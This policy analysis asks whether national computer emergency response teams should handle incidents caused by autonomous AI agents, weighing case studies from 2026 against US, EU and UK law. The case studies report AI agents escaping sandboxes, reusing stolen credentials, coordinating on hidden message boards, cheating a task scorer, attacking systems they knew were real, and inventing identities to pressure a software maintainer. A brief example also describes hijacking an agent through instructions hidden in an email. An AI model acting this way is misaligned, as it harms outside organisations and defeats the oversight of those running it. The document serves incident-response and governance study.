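# Should national computer emergency response teams handle incidents caused by autonomous AI agents?

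## What national response teams do and what an agent-caused incident is

A national response team is the body a state designates to receive reports of cyber incidents, coordinate the response and help resolve them. Many such teams have CERT (computer emergency response team) or CSIRT (computer security incident response team) in their names. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) fills this role. The teams developed to deal with human attackers and the malicious software that humans write. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Governments now have to decide whether the same teams should handle such incidents.

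The main alternative to a national response team is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes know more about how models behave than most response teams do, but testing models takes different skills from managing an emergency.

### Whom the teams serve and what they can order

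States have never agreed on a definition of a national response team. In *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Dominioni and Hinkel (2025) write that the teams tend to share a formal designation, a government-approved mandate, a set of services, and recognition from counterparts abroad. They list more than 140 states with such a team as of August 2025. The share of states with a team ranges from 96% in Europe to 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania, so an agent that operates across borders can easily reach a state that has no national team to contact.

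A team's constituency is the organisations it serves. Tunisia's team serves the whole country, according to *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (Duijnhoven, Poppink and colleagues, 2021), a guide for governments setting up a team. New Zealand at that time had one team for government and critical infrastructure and another for small businesses and the general public. Many countries serve only government bodies, critical infrastructure and perhaps some large businesses. A company that hosts AI models may fall outside such a constituency, and so may a developer whose agent attacks it.

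Incident response makes up only about a fifth of a typical emergency response team's activity today, according to Duijnhoven and colleagues, who trace the profession to the Internet Worm of 1988. The rest is prevention, detection, training and sharing information. Much of that work goes into earning people's trust before an incident, because a company that distrusts the team will not report one.

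Most of these teams advise and coordinate rather than give orders. A team can tell a company that an intruder is in its network, explain how to remove the intruder, and put the company in touch with others that have the same problem. The company decides whether to disconnect its servers. Dominioni and Hinkel write that most national teams operate "with executive authority" under some government department, so a few may do more than advise. But authority within government is not the same as the power to give orders to a private firm. They also warn that a team without formal arrangements has to rely on other teams in its country to share information voluntarily.

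### The steps of handling an incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and any organisation can apply it to its own incidents. A widely accepted reference for teams that serve other organisations is the *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019), published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of incident response teams. Together, the two documents show which steps a national team carries out itself and which it leaves to the victim.

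A response team's work starts with a report, and FIRST calls accepting reports the team's most important task. It expects reports from the team's constituency, researchers, other teams and automated alarms. Nelson and colleagues want every organisation to have a way for outsiders to report incidents too. Their example is a caller who complains that one of the organisation's computers is attacking the caller's systems. The victim of a runaway agent would make the same kind of call, if it could work out where the agent came from.

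The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the incident is real, how bad it is and who should deal with it. An apparent attack may be a misconfigured server or a failed disk. Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the affected systems are, what data is at stake and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival. Triage also settles jurisdiction. FIRST observes that an attack may start inside a team's constituency, target it, or affect it only as a side effect. It tells a team that does not serve the targets to forward the report securely to someone who does. Under that rule, a team that hears of a domestic developer's agent attacking a foreign company would pass the report to the victim or the victim's national team, but the rule would not require it to investigate the developer.

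A national team is most useful as a coordinator. It alerts everyone who is affected or able to help, tells them what it expects of them, and tracks who has done what. It also collects and shares findings as they come in, so that later victims can use what earlier ones learned.

Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, for example by blocking traffic, withdrawing passwords and access rights, or disconnecting a machine from the network. Both documents acknowledge that leaving an intruder alone for a while reveals more about its methods but risks letting it break into something else. National teams seldom contain incidents themselves. FIRST classes them as coordinating teams, which support others and sometimes help draw up the response plan. It notes that they often lack detailed technical knowledge of the compromised systems, and for the same reason suggests that the affected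 organisation is often best placed to find the root cause.

To recover once the intruder is out, staff delete malicious files, close the accounts the intruder used and fix the flaws that let it in. They then restore systems from clean backups and watch them closely for a while.

Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing many lessons from an incident as soon as someone learns them, whereas the older process left them until the end. When NIST published the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, most incidents were over in a day or two, so a review afterwards was soon enough. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Other companies may be running the same model when an agent causes an incident, which is a further reason to share lessons early.

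### AI agents and four kinds of event

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or credentials. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the goal. An ordinary chatbot is given a task and returns an answer, whereas an agent is given a goal, works out the steps and acts on real computers to reach it. An account of what went wrong therefore has to follow a whole sequence of reasoning, tool use and memory. International standards define an agent more loosely, as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which would include a robot vacuum cleaner. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) repeats this definition. The agents in the 2026 incidents fit the narrower definition and were built on large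 language models.

Developers commonly test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. When an agent gets out and does harm, the originating organisation is the developer, evaluator or deployer that was running the agent, and the affected organisation is the one whose systems or data the agent harmed. The two organisations may not have known of each other before the incident.

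People use "AI incident" for at least four different things, and a response team would have to treat them differently.

In a directed attack, a person deliberately uses agents to cause harm. For example, a criminal might instruct an agent to search hospital networks for an unpatched server and copy any patient records it finds. CISA has already warned of attack tools built from agents.

A hijacking also has a human attacker, but the agent belongs to somebody else. The usual method is to hide instructions in material the agent will read. For instance, an assistant that summarises incoming email might read a message with instructions to send the user's files to a stranger, and comply. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EchoLeak and ShareLeak among the flaws that leave agents open to attack. ShareLeak is in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known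 software flaws.

In an unintended intrusion, an agent breaks into someone else's systems with no human attacker involved and against the intention of the organisation running it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Pustozerova and colleagues mention incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to external systems.

Finally, an agent can cause damage without any breach of security. It might delete its user's only copy of the accounts while tidying up, or make a series of bad trades with money it had permission to invest. Japan's AI Safety Institute wants companies to prepare for a range of harms, including losses from agents' automated transactions.

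In the strict sense, an agent-caused incident is a harmful event in which an AI agent took the decisive steps without a person intending them. Only unintended intrusions and damage without a breach fit this definition. Directed attacks and hijackings have a human culprit, and response teams have dealt with such people for decades.

An unintended intrusion counts as a cyber incident under the definition that Nelson and colleagues take from US law. It covers any occurrence that, "without lawful authority", endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that violates the law or a security policy. The definition requires neither an attacker nor intent, so an agent that gets into a stranger's servers meets it just as a human intruder would.

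However, all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give after the definition begin with an attacker doing something. In a May 2026 NIST presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) sorted the roles AI can play in an incident into victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. The last includes an "autonomous campaign executor" working for an attacker. An agent that attacks with no attacker behind it does not fit well into any of these roles. Nelson also asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. The Hugging Face intrusion two months later is a fairly good example.

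Damage without a breach is harder to classify. Bad trades do not alter files or expose passwords, so the NIST definition does not cover them. The deleted accounts are a borderline case, because the information is no longer available but the user had given the agent full access to the folder. If the user's company had banned agents from touching financial records, the deletion would arguably violate a security policy and so meet the NIST definition. A response team would need to know what the agent had permission to do before it could decide whether the case was its responsibility.

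A mandate to handle "AI incidents" in general would bring in many cases that national response teams are poorly equipped to handle. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. The figure predates modern agents and depends on what the media chose to cover, so it is weak evidence about the mix today. But the unintentional failures included discrimination, user error and data drift (a model becoming less accurate as the world changes), and a team of network specialists can do little about any of these.

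Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that organisations often detect an AI incident first as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and learn only from later analysis that an AI system was behind it. An affected organisation sees strange logins and missing data, but may not know for days whether the cause is a criminal, a criminal's agent or a laboratory's stray agent. So whichever body a government makes responsible for unintended intrusions, some of the first calls will probably go to the response team.

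### Security, safety and the case that is both

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects a system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system. For example, a stolen database is a security problem, while a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is a safety problem. The professions have separated along the same line, with response teams working on security and AI safety institutes working mostly, though not only, on safety.

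An unintended intrusion by an AI agent is both a security breach and a malfunction. The affected organisation can respond as it would to any other break-in, by closing the hole, changing passwords and checking what was taken. The organisation whose agent broke in needs to find out why the agent did it and whether it would do it again.

Conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, assumes that an attacker exploits a flaw in a system and harms its operator, so patching the flaw reduces the danger. After an unintended intrusion by an agent, patching the victim's servers closes one route but makes the agent no less likely to look for another. The evidence about that tendency is in the transcript, the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs, which the originating organisation normally holds. FIRST's sensible advice to let the affected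 organisation find the root cause works much less well here, because that organisation can see how the agent got in but has no way to see why it tried.

Response teams may be the wrong people for the job, or they may need a partner who can read transcripts. The proposal from Japan's AI Safety Institute leans towards the second view. It would keep the existing incident response framework and add better ways to observe and control AI systems. But it mainly addresses organisations that run AI systems themselves, and does not settle what happens when the damage is at another company.

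For each of the four kinds of event, a national response team could lead (coordinate the response), assist (lend its contacts and technical skill while another body leads) or stay out. Directed attacks and hijackings look like incidents the teams already handle, except that they involve new tools. Bad trades look like a matter for a financial regulator. The choice is hard for unintended intrusions, because the team knows how to help the victim but may have neither the authority nor the expertise to question the organisation whose agent caused the intrusion.

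## The incidents of 2026 and who responded to them

Between July and September 2026, at least four cases came to light in which AI agents acted against outsiders' systems without being told to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The UK AI Security Institute caught agents trying to insert malicious code into a public software project, and independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a small German-language wiki. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

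In their main published accounts, the organisations involved do not describe a national response team helping to handle any of these incidents. A team could have helped without anyone mentioning it publicly. The accounts do show fairly well who noticed each incident, who told whom and who investigated, and therefore where a national response team might have helped.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack vulnerable software, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server that ran a program called Artifactory.

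Warning signs had been appearing at OpenAI for two months. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent that could not otherwise finish a spreadsheet task tried to get online through the package server on 8 May, but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had used the server to get online, and around that time an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, which they had found exposed on the web, to create a repository on the site. Although OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the later break-in, its agents were misusing other people's accounts seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed anything.

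On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the package server went down under the volume of agent activity, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the shared credentials agents had been using and reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The company says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant, and concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of these signals.

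A national response team would have known about none of this unless OpenAI had reported it, and a company has little reason to call the government about a crashed internal server. After 7 July the harm spread to outsiders:

- 8 July: agents reach the public internet again, through a flaw in the package server that nobody had known about, and set up a new message board.
- 9 and 10 July: agents find login credentials that users of Hugging Face and another service had left exposed online, and share them with one another.
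- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its live service. They run their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, collect further credentials and download four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has broken in. It does not know whose.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wants to know whether its own data is safe.
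- 19 July: a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Within six hours staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacts Hugging Face again. The two companies compare notes and realise that they are investigating the same incident.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

Press reports from July date some of these events a day or so earlier or later. Reuters, for example, dated the escape to around 9 July. OpenAI's later report is the better source for what happened inside the company because it draws on the company's own logs.

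Hugging Face noticed the intruder well before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. The disclosure dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. But Tom's Hardware, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on 11 July. The company fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and brought in outside forensic specialists. Its own staff went through more than 17,000 recorded events with an openly available AI model, after commercial models had refused the work.

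Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the agents. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the bureau declined to comment, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

When the companies compared findings on 20 July, they learned that the name of OpenAI's package server had come up in Hugging Face's investigation. Nobody has published the date when Hugging Face first saw the name. If it was before 19 July, someone who recognised the name could have warned OpenAI in time to prevent agents from breaking out of their containers that day and taking control of parts of OpenAI's cloud systems. A coordinating team's job is to match one organisation's clues with another's. This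 is probably the best argument in the case for involving one, although it holds only if Hugging Face saw the name early enough.

The agents also harmed other outsiders. They stored files using an account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief confirmed the break-in on 28 July. Modal's own platform stayed secure.

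OpenAI ran its own investigation with outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

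Their account of the motive is odd but convincing. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check their methods. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says more simply that they were looking for solutions online. Hugging Face could not have established the motive from its own logs, because the explanation was in transcripts held by OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf could see only that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a criminal might sell.

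Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. Their investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own response or the later attack on its infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies for access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Wijk and colleagues concede that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The findings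 about what the agents did rest on more than a thousand transcripts and are probably sound, but no outsider has had the access needed to judge how well OpenAI handled the incident.

The chapter on the initial response in OpenAI's report mentions the lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog. The report does not mention CISA, any other national response team or any other government agency. It concentrates on technical lessons, so OpenAI may have contacted agencies that it left out. The FBI may also have passed on to CISA what Hugging Face reported to it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, urges Congress to ask, among other questions, whom OpenAI's internal rules required it to notify. The memo notes that what the public learns about the incident depends on voluntary disclosure.

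Some private bodies reacted quickly. On 24 July OT-ISAC, which shares threat warnings among operators of industrial equipment, published an information-only notice, *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, issued emergency guidance with a checklist for security managers.

Politicians responded later. On 31 July, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar also wrote to ask whether the company knew of any similar cases. Nolan cites Ryan as saying that OpenAI refused to answer their questions.

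### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings. Staff began reading transcripts on Thursday 23 July, saw signs the same day that Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations. By Friday they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude had broken into the systems of a real organisation, and four of those six runs hit the same one.

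Irregular, a company that builds test environments for Anthropic, had set up exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left it connected, so the models reached real systems without escaping from anything. Because Claude believed it was offline, it generally took those systems for part of the exercise.

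In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's reasoning shows that it recognised at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

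On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. By 30 July, when Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third.

In this case, a reporting line for victims would have been useless, at least for the two that Anthropic reached. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by going back through its records, which it did because another company had gone public. A national response team could have helped more at the next stage. Such teams keep lists of security contacts and pass on warnings every day, so one might have found someone at the third organisation faster than a stranger could. Anthropic gave the PyPI team the technical traces of the malicious package, but it does not say whether anyone warned the owners of the other 14 systems that had run it.

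Anthropic and Irregular investigated the incidents together, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR. Anthropic mentions no government body in its account, and argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That argument seems right for the open internet connection, which any competent security team could diagnose, but less persuasive for the four runs of Opus 4.7, where the model continued after the evidence had changed.

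### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In the third case, a government body was running the agents. In late July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was testing how well seven models could attack simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

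The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. AISI declared a security incident and, within an hour of the alert, had ended every run and isolated the machines.

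AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, the agent researched the people who maintained the software project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, so this was a near miss, though AISI admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several places.

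AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its account, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties. AISI gives no dates for these conversations. The news was public by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported it for civil servants.

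The UK's national response team is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In its account, AISI recommends the NCSC's guidance and free warning service to businesses, but does not say whether the NCSC took part in the response. Both bodies work for the same government, so they may well have talked.

AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate its own test, and planned a review by METR. It was studying both the security failure and the model's behaviour, and checking past tests for similar conduct it might have missed. When it published its account, it could not yet say when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the test. That does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions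 it needed.

The case complicates the argument for having AI safety institutes lead the response to agent-caused incidents. AISI found the problem quickly, contained it and published a frank account, but as the lead authority it would have been in charge of investigating itself.

### The German-language wiki

DseWiki is a wiki for German-speaking programmers that anyone could edit. It is 25 years old and had largely fallen asleep. News reports called it a German website, but it runs on a service operated by one man, Helmut Leitner, in the Austrian city of Graz, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, points out. The programmer Simon Willison has put together a timeline of the agents' activity, and later events come from press reports:

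- 24 May: agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki.
- 2 June: a volunteer moderator notices and starts deleting what looks like spam.
- 16 June: the activity explodes, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and create backup copies with names that begin with ZZZ.
- 22 June: the activity stops.
- 1 and 2 July: a last burst of edits appears, on a different topic.
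- Late August: independent researchers come across the pages while searching the web for stray agents.
- 4 September: the researchers publish their findings, and Reuters reports them. Leitner puts editing behind a password.
- 7 September: the European Commission confirms that OpenAI has sent it an incident report.

The agents were answering timed research questions, and later groups got the same questions as earlier ones, so an answer left on the wiki could save another agent the work. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to let them read the web without writing to it, but the wiki's old software accepted edits in a form that the sandbox treated as reading. These agents did not have to break out of a closed environment, and researchers believe they were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

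The moderator was the first to notice the posts, nine days after they began, and had nobody obvious to call. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. At the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while agents added 400.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out, and the company has not said. In the Reuters report of 4 September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite people familiar with the matter who say that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The researchers suspect that OpenAI knew sooner. Nolan reports that they found the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site, and that they infer employees saw the pages and shut the agents down.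 OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation and argues that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of misbehaviour. None of these accounts describes OpenAI contacting Leitner.

The people who investigated in public were volunteers. They linked the agents to OpenAI through circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had names that suggested the company, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI later confirmed the incident. Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that by 10 September a group of volunteers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Cornelißen, in *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026), put the number at more than 20, not counting the wiki. On most of the new sites, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell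 who was running the agents. A response team can at least ask a cloud provider which customer sent the traffic, and a provider is more likely to answer a government agency than a volunteer.

People dispute whether this was a cyber incident. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. Cornelißen notes that Reuters later reviewed the wider activity and called it "closer to spam". A national response team that ranked its cases by severity would probably have put a defaced hobby wiki near the bottom, and would have had no reason to guess that a leading AI company had lost track of its agents.

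The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises developers of the most capable models, is the only government body with a confirmed role. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was looking into the incident and was in close contact with OpenAI, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He would not say when the company's report had arrived. The date matters because the law requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

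The AI Office is a regulator and does not help a wiki's owner clean up. The site is in Austria, where the national response team is CERT.at, not Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Seetharaman and Satter mention neither agency. Both may have known more than they have said, but Leitner's moderator seems to have dealt with the agents alone.

A similar incident followed a month later on a larger site. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it linked to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the site's operator was again the one to find the problem.

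### How long detection and notification took

The delays below start at the first known harm or attempted harm to the affected organisation, except in the fourth column, where they start when the originating organisation realised what its agents had done. For Anthropic, they refer to the earliest incident, which the company dates only to April. Where the dates are public, the originating organisation told its victims within three days of finding out, so most of the delay came before it knew. A short legal deadline for reporting would do little to reduce that delay, since such deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

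| Case and start date | Affected organisation noticed | Originating organisation noticed | Originating organisation told the affected one | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11 July | Within about 2 days | 8 days to the alert, 9 days to the link with Hugging Face | Same day | 5 days (from Hugging Face), 10 days (from OpenAI) |
| Anthropic, April | Neither of the two reached by 30 July had noticed | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days for the two it reached; third not reached by 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |
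| UK AI Security Institute, 25 July | A maintainer rejected the code; date not published | 3 days | Before publication; date not published | At most 12 days |
| OpenAI and DseWiki, 24 May | 9 days | Not known; 29 days or less if the researchers' inference is right | Not known | 103 days |

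## The legal mandate and powers of national response teams

A national response team can handle an incident caused by an agent only if the event legally counts as an incident, someone involved belongs to the team's constituency, and the team has enough power to be useful. American, EU and British law gives these teams far more scope to help the affected organisation than to make demands of the organisation the agent came from.

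### Which events count

CISA works under section 650 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2024), which defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. Like NIST's definition, it mentions neither an attacker nor intent. Congress probably left these out deliberately, since it included an adversary in at least one neighbouring definition. A "supply chain compromise" has to be something that an adversary exploits or could exploit.

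What matters is authority, and OpenAI's agents had no right to enter Hugging Face's servers with other people's credentials.

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors and tasks for national response teams. Article 6 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that run on a network. The definition doesn't depend on who caused the event or whether they were authorized to act. A flood in a server room would qualify, so Europe's teams already have a mandate to handle incidents that involve no crime.

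The two definitions also differ on narrow escapes. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a maintainer rejected the agent's malicious code before it could do harm. Under the American definition, that could still be an incident, because the danger was arguably imminent. Under NIS2, it would be a "near miss", which is not an incident, although national teams can receive reports about it.

| Kind of event | US definition (section 650) | EU definition (NIS2, Article 6) |
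|---|---|---|
| Directed attack | Qualifies | Qualifies if the attack compromises data or services |
| Hijacking | Qualifies, because the user never authorised the attacker's instructions | Qualifies if the agent compromises data or services |
| Unintended intrusion | Qualifies, even if harm was only imminent | Qualifies if the agent compromises data or services; otherwise a near miss |
| Damage without a breach | Mostly falls outside, because the agent had permission | Deleted accounts qualify; bad trades do not |

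Section 650 and NIS2 differ on damage without a breach. The agent that deletes its user's accounts had permission to work in the folder, so it probably did not act "without lawful authority", as Section 650 requires. NIST's guidance could cover such a case through its clause on security policy violations, but Section 650 has no such clause. The Homeland Security Acquisition Regulations' *Definitions*, which apply to contractors of CISA's parent department, include that clause and add breaches of acceptable use policies. Under NIS2, the deletion counts because the files are unavailable, whether or not the agent had permission. Neither Section 650 nor NIS2 covers bad trades.

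DseWiki, the German-language wiki, is a harder case than the table suggests. Anyone could edit it, so OpenAI could argue under the American wording that its agents had as much authority to post there as any other visitor. That argument is weaker under the EU wording, because the agents added pages faster than a moderator could delete them, which plausibly compromised the integrity of the site's data. The EU definition is the relevant one because the operator is in Austria.

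Working practice in the United States may be narrower than the statute. Nelson notes that NIST and a CISA playbook share a working definition of AI incidents. The definition covers an AI system that is the victim or target of an attack, but not one that deceives people. It is unclear from Nelson's slides whether it covers an AI system that carries out an attack. CISA could correct this by revising its playbook, without a new law.

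### Whom the teams serve

Another section of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, contains CISA's main operating provisions. It allows CISA to give technical help on request to "Federal and non-Federal entities", rather than only to a closed list of members. Hugging Face, Modal and OpenAI could all have asked for help, but none had a right to it, because the statute leaves each decision to the CISA director's "sole and unreviewable discretion".

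The incident reporting law that Congress passed in 2022 imposes duties on a narrower group, the "covered entities". These are organisations in a critical infrastructure sector that also meet criteria in a CISA regulation. The presidential directive that lists the sectors includes information technology but does not list AI separately. A large AI developer or a model-hosting platform might therefore qualify as an information technology company, though a small evaluator has a much weaker claim to be critical infrastructure.

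NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large organisations of the types listed in its two annexes, and to smaller ones only in special cases, such as the sole provider of an essential service in a country. National teams must cover at least these organisations, and a government can let its team cover others. The annexes include cloud computing services, data centres, managed IT services and research organisations, but have no separate category for AI developers.

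Much then depends on what else the company does. Under the directive, a cloud service offers remote access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Modal, which rents out computing power, easily fits this definition. Hugging Face probably does too, at least for the part of its business that runs customers' models. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet could reasonably argue that it is or isn't a cloud service, since its customers use its computers but do not manage them.

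A developer might also count as a research organisation, which the directive defines as an entity whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would not meet that definition, but a commercial one such as Irregular might.

The choice of category matters when the company is outside Europe. The directive provides for foreign cloud providers, and some other businesses, to have a representative in the EU whom a national team can contact instead of the company. Research organisations are not among those businesses. If an American developer counts only as a research organisation, a European team with an urgent question may have to work out for itself whom to contact.

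The one-man service that hosts DseWiki is almost certainly too small to fall under NIS2. Austria's national team could choose to help it, but the directive requires the team to assist only organisations within its scope. Other victims fall more clearly within a national team's remit. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health website around September, and government systems are traditionally the core of a national team's constituency.

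UK law is still changing. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025. Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) explains that it would extend the existing rules to managed service providers, data centres and designated critical suppliers. The House of Commons sent it to the Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the legislation as proposed. Even after it passes, much of the detail will have to wait for consultation and secondary legislation. Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026) anticipated full effect by 2028.

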